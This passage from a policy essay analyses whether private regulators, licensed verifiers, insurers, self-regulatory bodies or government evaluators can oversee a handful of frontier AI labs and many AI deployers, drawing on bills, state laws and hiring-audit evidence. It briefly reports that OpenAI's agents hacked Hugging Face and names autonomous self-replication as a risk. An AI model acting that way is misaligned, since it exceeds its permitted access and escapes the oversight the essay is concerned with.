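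That is encouraging, but it was a single decision by a lab that was publicly arguing for outside scrutiny. The public may also not find out when a lab drops an evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company approved what METR disclosed about the company's private information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which included a "silent exit option". If this let a company withdraw unannounced, as the name suggests, the public wouldn't know how many had left.

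Labs can also put pressure on evaluators without dropping them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to this. A lab that offers three days of testing instead of three weeks can blame its launch schedule, which may be the real reason.

Donations protect an evaluator's income when a lab shuts it out, so the financial loss in the honesty condition is close to zero. But donations don't replace access, and a donor might be patient for only a year or two. An evaluator without access for longer would probably have to change its work or shrink.

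Licensed regulators would also differ from today's evaluators because a lab would need their approval. An unfavorable report now causes a lab some embarrassment and perhaps a few weeks of extra work, so the lab has little reason to punish the evaluator. It would lose much more if a regulator held up a release. Nobody has seen how a frontier lab treats an evaluator with that power, because nothing obliged Anthropic to satisfy METR before releasing a model.

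## Laws and proposals for overseeing a handful of developers

METR and the other evaluators work inside the labs by invitation. In 2026, US legislators began to require outside assessment, and the thresholds in their laws and bills roughly indicate how many clients private regulators could expect. In the table, "verifier" means any outside body that assesses a developer, whether the law calls it an IVO, an auditor or an evaluator. The company counts are estimates.

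| Law or proposal | Who must buy | Companies covered | Who picks the verifier | If no verifier is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), upper tier | "Very large" frontier developers | About five | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The duty doesn't begin |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | "Large" and "very large" frontier developers | The same five and perhaps a few more | The developer | No exception |
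| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | About five | The developer | The duty begins on January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Volunteers | The developer | No duty to buy |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Volunteers | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | No duty to buy |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Up to about a dozen | The developer | The developer may go ahead after a search |

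### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, each with its own methods, and the largest developers would have to hire one. The government would set the required outcome, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet this standard when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, such as the risk of helping to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

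Both tiers cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and both set financial thresholds that cover the previous three years and include affiliates. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The five US companies that spend the most on computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) probably qualify. Microsoft and Amazon would easily pass the revenue test, so their status probably depends on how large a model they have trained. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as labs that would have been audited twice a year under an earlier draft.

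The lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, which could add a few well-funded start-ups. Developers in this tier must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor needs no license but must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. A very large developer must buy both this audit and the IVO's assessments.

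The number of clients could fall over time. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years to keep out developers whose work poses no catastrophic risk. As computing gets cheaper, more companies would cross a fixed threshold, but the reviews would tend to remove them, so IVOs and their investors can't count on gaining clients.

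The sponsors seem to have expected a thin market, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs hold licenses, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps new ones out. The reports would alert Congress to a shortage but would not give IVOs more clients.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its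 supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What an IVO could lose

A license applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff, its subcontractors, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A strict reading of independence could exclude some of today's evaluators, such as Transluce, which depends partly on gifts from lab employees.

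Revocation would be mandatory in several cases, including when an IVO departs seriously from its plan, its methods become obsolete, or a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. Applied as written, this would put r, the chance of revocation in the honesty condition, close to 1. But the Under Secretary would first have to find that one of these cases had occurred. If there were only two IVOs, an official who didn't want to lose one could avoid revocation by not investigating closely or by calling a failure minor.

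The bill makes an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This protects honest IVOs from reckless clients. It also gives every IVO a reason to recommend a long list of corrective actions, since omitting a necessary one might threaten its license but including an unnecessary one doesn't.

The FRONTIER Act would also make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be found to have committed such misconduct. Immunity would address Brundage and colleagues' worry that auditors would turn down the riskiest systems. But it would remove the fear of lawsuits that Reynolds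 and Francis credited for accountants' strictness, leaving licensing as the main way to keep IVOs strict.

Some of the bill's provisions make it harder for a developer to punish a strict IVO. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't hide a finding by hiring another IVO. The Under Secretary can also order a licensed IVO to reproduce or validate a finding, much as the engineering colleges rechecked readings in Gujarat. The bill doesn't specify when a developer may change IVOs. Unless the regulations do, a developer could replace a strict IVO before its next report.

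The IVO would have less power over its clients than Hadfield and Clark's regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. It would recommend corrective actions and then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The IVO's limited power gives a lab less reason to want a lenient one, but it also means that an ordinary adverse report might not delay anything.

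### Different answers to a shortage

The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The government would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and applicants would need time to apply, so the duty would probably begin about two years after the bill became law. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. A lab that opposed it would therefore benefit from a shortage of qualified IVOs, and could help cause one by hiring the people an IVO would need.

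Another weakness in the wording is that the first IVO's license starts the one-year clock for all five labs, even if that IVO has enough staff for only two. The other three would have to find another IVO or each face fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is far more than any fee in the earlier examples, so labs would compete for any licensed IVO. The Under Secretary could then license weaker applicants or decline to enforce the rule.

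The bill has no matching provision for a market that loses its only IVO. Labs would still have to retain one but would have no legal way to comply, which would be a strong argument against revoking the only IVO's license.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act the first US law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the act's financial threshold at $500 million, the same as California's, so it probably covers about the same five companies.

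A fixed date gives auditors and their investors almost 18 months to prepare for demand they know is coming. If there are too few good auditors by then, the labs will have to use whoever is available. A compliance audit is probably easier to supply than an IVO's assessment, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised without deciding whether the promise was good enough. Auditors of online platforms in Europe were also more willing to report failures on concrete duties than on vague ones.

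The FRONTIER Act could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, incident reporting and related areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the act's targets. This would spare developers overlapping audits, but an auditor preparing for 2028 has to consider that its state market might disappear.

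Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation for a given launch if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

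This exception prevents a scarce evaluator from holding up a launch or charging whatever it likes. But it gives the lab more power, because the lab searches for evaluators, decides who is qualified, and proposes the terms. A lab that offers a week of limited access might get no acceptable replies and then proceed without an evaluator. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, could check whether the search was genuine, but it would have to do so quickly to affect the launch.

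### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 changed a great deal before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. An earlier version would have protected developers from lawsuits over harm their AI caused if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil mistakenly wrote on July 29 that the bill had failed.

The signed law creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of IVOs, and brings together working groups to identify safety standards. The announcement does not list protection from lawsuits among the law's provisions.

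AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The two California laws regulate the supply of verifiers without requiring anyone to hire one. If registration is expensive, it would burden small evaluators most and could reduce the supply.

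Connecticut kept a weaker legal benefit for companies certified by an IVO, which Weil describes as an advantage in court but not full protection. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs under a pilot lasting several years. Five would be more than the two regulators that frontier labs alone could support in the first break-even example. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend rules for licensing IVOs and could consider a bill in early 2027.

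### The power to walk away

A lab that dislikes its regulator has to find another under a compulsory scheme, but under a voluntary scheme it can also choose to have none. This strengthens the lab's position even if it never leaves, because the regulator knows that an adverse finding might drive the lab out of the scheme altogether, not just to a competitor.

A voluntary market could also collapse if a few large clients left. If three of the six labs in the first break-even example opted out, the other three would provide $18 million after serving costs, enough to cover one regulator's $15 million fixed cost. If a fourth left, the remaining two would provide only $12 million, and the last regulator would close, leaving the two labs that wanted oversight without it.

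Meta made such a choice in July 2025, when it announced that it would not sign the EU's code, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta still has to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act and show in another way that it does. A lab that ignores California's framework gives up much less than Meta did.

The liability shield was meant to keep labs from leaving. If a lab faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment, full protection would be worth about $10 million a year, enough to pay the fee in the example. But the shield also creates the problem that Weil identifies, since a shielded lab has a reason to do only what earns the shield. It would also want the IVO that granted the shield most easily. Without the shield, California's IVOs have less to offer labs, but they are also less likely to attract labs looking for legal protection.

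A law can require developers to buy outside assessments without settling who chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that these assessments still come from vendors the companies select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Illinois adopted anything like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or its common fund for paying them.

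### A self-regulatory body

If five labs can't support competing regulators, a government could design a system without competition. One option is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's oversight. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, recommends this model in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). His main example is FINRA, which every US brokerage must join.

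Under his plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the self-regulatory organization. The Frontier Model Forum, which included every major US lab except xAI when he wrote, would take on this role. Each member would have a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The organization could require tests before a launch, suspend a model or fine its developer, but the agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them.

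Thomas thinks a single set of rules would relieve the pressure on labs to cut corners to launch first. Compulsory membership would hold all of them to one standard, and a statute would protect their cooperation from antitrust claims. Competing regulators can increase this pressure, because each lab can look for the one that delays it least.

He also argues that regulatory markets would duplicate work, because the government has to develop and run its own tests to know whether a private regulator's results are valid. A self-regulatory organization could do the audits itself, or hire auditors and give them detailed procedures that are easier to check than outcomes. This criticism is fair if a government wants to verify every result, but a government that repeated only a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat, would duplicate much less.

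The body would have no trouble covering its costs. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, an average of about $430,000 for each of its more than 3,000 members. An AI body with a tenth of that budget and a dozen members would cost each member about $11 million a year. No lab could threaten to leave, so q in the honesty condition would be zero.

But the labs would have power inside the organization instead. Thomas concedes that a dozen members would each have outsized influence, and recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. The SEC now requires independent directors to hold a majority on FINRA's board. Under the same rule, a board with seats for all 12 members would need at least 13 independent directors. Those directors would need to understand frontier models without depending on the companies that build them, and they would have to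 come from the same small pool of people as the staff.

Thomas also sees an advantage in the small number of labs. A fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but the public and the agency could watch a dozen labs closely. He thinks the labs have little need to write rules that keep out newcomers, since the billions needed for computing already do that. This is probably right for companies trying to build the best model, but less convincing for those a few months behind, whose training costs are falling quickly and for whom an expensive rule might matter.

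Unlike INPO, FINRA uses its own staff to conduct examinations. An AI body with permanent examiners would likewise not need to ask rivals to inspect each other, but it would still have to prevent the companies on its board from seeing what the examiners learned.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer would take over the IVO's job. Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known private certifier, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. Weil thinks it earned its authority while it answered to the insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

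An insurer with one lab as a client has a much better reason to be careful than an IVO with one. Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $1 billion and prices the policy for a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim. If the real chance is 2 percent, the insurer loses an extra $10 million a year on average, whether or not the government notices and however many other clients it has. An IVO that overlooks the same danger loses money only if the government catches the mistake and takes its license.

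This works only if the insurer has enough capital. If it had only $100 million to lose before going bankrupt, the extra risk would cost it just $1 million a year, while the premium would be more than $10 million. Weil would have the government check that insurers stay solvent, which it already knows how to do, instead of judging which models are safe.

A shortage of clients is also a problem for insurers, who usually rely on pooling many independent risks to make total claims predictable. If five labs each had a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, expected claims would be $50 million a year, but the standard deviation would be about $220 million, more than four times as much. With 5,000 such companies, the standard deviation would be about 14 percent of expected claims.

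With only five labs, insurers also have little evidence for setting prices. If each lab has a 1 percent chance of a claim each year, there is a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) that none of them makes a claim in ten years. If the chance is 3 percent, there is still a 22 percent chance of no claims. An insurer could undercharge by two thirds for ten years and appear to be doing well. Competition may make the error worse, since a lab will tend to choose the cheapest policy, which often comes from the insurer that most underestimates the risk.

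Weil responds that insurers can offer coverage without a loss record if they can set a price they are willing to accept. They covered satellite launches before there was any history of satellite losses, and nuclear insurance pools formed before any of the reactors they covered had melted down. An insurer could base its premium on a model's test results, computing power and planned uses. It could also charge more when a lab was hard to evaluate, so a lab would save money by opening itself to inspection. Policies would usually last a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or publishing a model's weights, would prompt a new assessment.

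This is a good answer to the claim that insurers could not set a price at all, but it gives less reason to think the price would be accurate, because insurers would still be guessing, however cautiously. Large insurers can spread a lab's risk across their other business, such as ships and buildings, so they don't need thousands of labs to stay solvent. They would still need that many to learn whether their estimates were right. Bearing the risk therefore addresses the incentive to be lenient better than it addresses the lack of evidence.

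Thomas doubts that the coverage would be large enough. The pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, he writes, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. The $1 billion claim in the example would be twice the nuclear limit, and it is the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage. He adds that, after decades of failure, cyber insurers have reduced their clients' risks mainly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. Frontier labs presumably take most of these measures already, so an insurer would have to know what else to demand.

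Weil suggests that when a catastrophe caused by one frontier developer exceeds the limits of insurance, all of them should pay a share of the excess, as US nuclear reactor operators do. Having few companies would help because each would owe a larger share. If five labs split a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion, which would give it a strong reason to care how its rivals behaved. Thomas objects that the labs would be regulating one another through private bargains, without the public process that a self-regulatory organization would have. Weil also wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones.

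### Government evaluators

A government could also test the models itself. Labs can't dismiss a public evaluator or threaten its fees, and it doesn't need several clients to survive. It would be fairly small, since putting teams like METR's at all five labs would take about 30 people, plus those who built the tests. Private regulators need a skilled public body to check them anyway, so a government with five companies to watch might reasonably do without them.

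In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would override state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Later that month, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

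The center has little power over the labs. An executive order in June created a 30-day window in which developers can give the government early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the government can't use the window to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Because labs can refuse access, they have much the same leverage over a government tester as over a private one.

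The center has also had trouble staying independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the labs for money, but it depends on politicians for its budget, its leaders and its freedom to publish. An administration that wanted a national champion to launch quickly could press it to be lenient, and one that disliked a particular lab could press it to be harsh. Moving evaluation into government would make the evaluator depend on one administration instead of five labs, and that administration may care more or less about safety than the labs do. The pay and hiring rules that Thomas blames for keeping experts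 out of government would also remain.

A public evaluator would also find it hard to measure risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. If one office chose all the tests, its mistakes would affect the oversight of every lab, whereas several private regulators might make different mistakes.

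Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would assess the models and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend one. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. A provisional suspension order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written reasons, would last 90 days unless renewed on fresh findings, and could be challenged in court. These limits protect a developer from a hostile administration better than they protect the public from one that favors the developer, because the bill would not require the Secretary to act on an IVO's warning. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the IVO's regular report within 30 days, so an administration that ignored a serious finding might have to defend that decision publicly.

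## Whether private regulators suit companies that deploy AI better

The laws and bills that require outside assessment cover about five companies. Thousands of others deploy AI, usually a model that someone else made. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans and employers to sort résumés.

Most of Hadfield and Clark's examples, such as self-driving cars, banks and drones, belong to this larger group; the exception is red-teaming frontier models. They also suggest that a regulator of AI in hiring could win a license by showing that its methods achieve a government's goal of nondiscrimination.

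Deployers seem to avoid every form of the "too few clients" problem. Thousands of companies can share the fixed costs of several regulators, and a regulator with 50 clients risks little by failing one of them. Many of the harms also happen often enough to be measured. Suppose hiring software advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With about 390 of each, a test with the same standards as the earlier comparison of regulators would detect the gap 80 percent of the time. A large employer might get that many applications for one opening, whereas the comparison of frontier regulators needed about 435 lab-years for each regulator.

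The argument is strong enough to test, although some harms from deployed AI are harder to count. A gap in hiring rates may have a lawful explanation, and years may pass before anyone learns that a hospital's software missed a tumor.

### New York's market for hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to get a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In the example above, this "impact ratio" is 0.8 for women. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city law sets no minimum, and the city does not license auditors. The law is therefore a test of requiring many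 companies to buy audits, but not of a full regulatory market.

Auditors found few clients. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports from 31 organizations in a search that ended in November 2024. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500 had an audit. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

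The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other judgments. Two employers can use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. If an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result.

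Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the students' supervisors as saying that company lawyers may consider breaking the audit law less risky than publishing evidence for a lawsuit.

Eleven auditors produced the 44 reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) accounted for 56 percent. There were fewer than three publishing organizations per auditor, about the same ratio as six labs shared between two regulators. These auditors surely had other income, and some clients may have kept their audits private. But the market was small despite a very large number of potential clients, because the law let those clients decide whether they needed an audit.

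### What the auditors did

Some of the audits were poor. Auditors can use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16 percent of the reports were based on invented data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information was more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were rejected women, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have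 been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the auditor failed a tool.

This may be leniency, but it doesn't show that employers sought out lenient auditors. Thirteen of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. An employer might stay because its auditor is lenient, good or familiar. An employer with a bad result can also choose not to publish it, which is easier than switching auditors. That could explain why 96 percent of the impact ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8. In the larger sample, however, 53 percent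 of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so many auditors did report low ratios. Doing so may have been easier because a low ratio did not stop the employer from using the tool.

The market did produce some of the technology that Hadfield and Clark hope for. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance. But the software automates the minimum tests that the law requires, and they warn about the quality of the data, the groups the tests leave out and the choice of metrics.

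Much of the trouble came from the rules. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor. Auditors and their clients had to work this out between themselves, much as European auditors and online platforms did with systemic risk.

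### How the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer protection department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the auditors' independence and methods, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

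The department relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected 75 percent of their calls. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, produced a fifth of the audit reports, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it more business.

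If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6 percent of them. The city had no license to revoke when it caught an auditor. If it had, and had revoked the license in about one in six of those cases, an auditor with 50 equal clients would have had reason to be honest even at that detection rate. An auditor with four clients would not have, even if the city had revoked the license every time.

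The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, saying that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Having many clients makes oversight harder, because a city department can't study every employer the way a government could study each of five labs. Hadfield and Clark would have the department oversee the auditors instead. That would have been practical with only 11 auditors, but it wasn't part of the department's job.

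### Counting the inspectors in Britain

Britain doesn't require companies to buy AI audits, but many firms there sell them or similar services. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the government's technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied "AI assurance", a broad term for measuring and vouching for AI systems. They employed about 12,572 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy.

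Only some of those 524 firms are potential private regulators. Just 84 specialize in assurance, up from 17 in a government study the year before. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Many of the services are consulting, training or software tools, not independent inspection. The count also leaves out nonprofits, so it would miss an organization like METR. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a smaller figure of 161 UK-based firms and says independent third parties make up a relatively small part of the market.

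Most of the specialists are very small. On average, each adds about £4.3 million to the economy, well below the $15 million fixed cost in the earlier example of a frontier regulator. Their main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay for other kinds of checks. A firm this size could inspect a bank's lending software but would have trouble setting up a secure laboratory for testing unreleased models.

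The British government's roadmap describes the quality of inspectors' work as "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists unequal information among the barriers to growth. If customers can't tell a careful inspector from a careless one, the careful one will find it hard to charge more, however many competitors there are.

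The government considered accrediting assurance firms but decided the market was not mature enough, so it chose to start with a code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, found a similar problem when they interviewed 15 professionals and experts. Their interviewees broadly agreed that the work takes technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but not on how much of each or who should certify it. Some doubted that certification would improve the work. A government that can't yet accredit an assurance firm would also struggle to license a private regulator, since it would need to judge the regulator's methods as well as its competence, and this difficulty matters more than the number of firms available.

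### Security reports and certificates for AI agents

Computer security has had a large market for inspection for much longer. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how well a company, usually a software supplier, protects its customers' data. The supplier chooses and pays the firm, and decides whether the report covers only security or also topics such as privacy. Many accounting firms can do the work, and business customers often ask for a report before they buy.

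SOC 2 therefore has a source of demand that New York's audits lack. The customer reading the report could lose money in a data breach, so it has some reason to want a thorough inspection. A job applicant has no influence over an employer's auditor. But a customer that only needs a document for its files will accept a superficial report, and the supplier will prefer the cheapest firm that can provide one. Suppliers usually share these reports in confidence, so it is hard to tell from outside which kind of customer is more common, whereas New York's audits were public enough for researchers to find the random numbers.

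Strict certification, by contrast, can drive companies away when it is voluntary. The British roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. A regulator competing for deployers that are free to leave would have to be quick and cheap, which would limit how much it could test.

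Certificates for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are newer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 and combines certification with insurance. This combination suits deployers better than labs. An insurer that covers an agent it certified may have to pay claims if its certification was too lenient, as in Weil's proposal, and with hundreds of small policies it would soon learn from claims whether its tests work. But the certificates are too recent for there to be much evidence from claims.

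New suppliers are fairly easy to find. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK* reports that 111 British firms now explicitly sell security for AI systems, up 68 percent from the previous count, and that 32 of them specialize in it.

### What a deployer's regulator can't see

An employer usually leases its hiring software from a vendor, which may have built it on a frontier lab's model. In that case, the employer's auditor is two contracts away from the lab. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically lack access to the software's inner workings and training data. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* explains that the law doesn't require vendors to cooperate. Some vendors are reluctant to share data because they fear liability, and others don't have data on applicants' race and sex.

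A government could require the vendor to buy the audit instead, and New York's auditors have already moved in that direction. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contain identical results that probably come from a single analysis of HireVue's software. One thorough audit of a vendor costs less than hundreds of partial ones, but it reveals little about a particular employer, which may set its own cutoff score.

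It also reduces the number of clients. The 31 organizations in New York used tools from 22 vendors, and those vendors might in turn depend on models from three or four labs. The regulators best placed to examine the technology would therefore have the fewest clients, and a regulator that wanted to examine the models would again have only a few frontier developers as potential clients.

A shared model also makes a long client list less informative. If 200 deployers use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of independent cases,

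n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of clients and ρ is the correlation between their incidents. If ρ is 0.05, 200 clients provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. If it is 0.2, they provide about as much as five, which is roughly the number of frontier labs. A government checking whether a regulator's clients exceed a ceiling on incidents could then blame the regulator for a lab's mistake, or credit it for a lab's good work.

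Regulators of deployers could still help oversee labs. If hospitals, banks and schools all reported the same strange behavior in a lab's model, their regulators could alert the lab's regulator, which might otherwise see only the lab's own tests.

The gravest risks can arise without an outside deployer. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can ask a lab's own chatbot, and a thief can copy a model before any customer has used it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. If a lab keeps its most capable model for internal research, regulators that oversee only deployers would never examine it.

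### Verifiers for both groups

Fathom, which is funded by philanthropists and refuses corporate donations, argues that independent verification would benefit both developers and deployers. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, propose a version of the idea in which several IVOs would compete over each kind of risk, such as biological weapons, autonomous replication, child safety or self-harm.

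Hadfield and Freedman expect much of the demand for verification to come from existing institutions. A developer facing a lawsuit could point to its verification as evidence of care, and a bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer had acted reasonably unless the other side showed otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments and large companies could refuse to buy from anyone else. SOC 2 reports spread in a similar way, so this could attract many clients. But it has the same weakness, because a buyer that wants only the certificate has little reason to care how strict the IVO was.

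Licensing IVOs by type of risk makes it easier to see where competition might work. Hundreds of companies offer chatbots, games or tutoring apps to children, and could support several verifiers of child safety. Only the labs would need verification for the risk of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without permission. Child safety clients would not enlarge the replication market unless the same organization served both markets.

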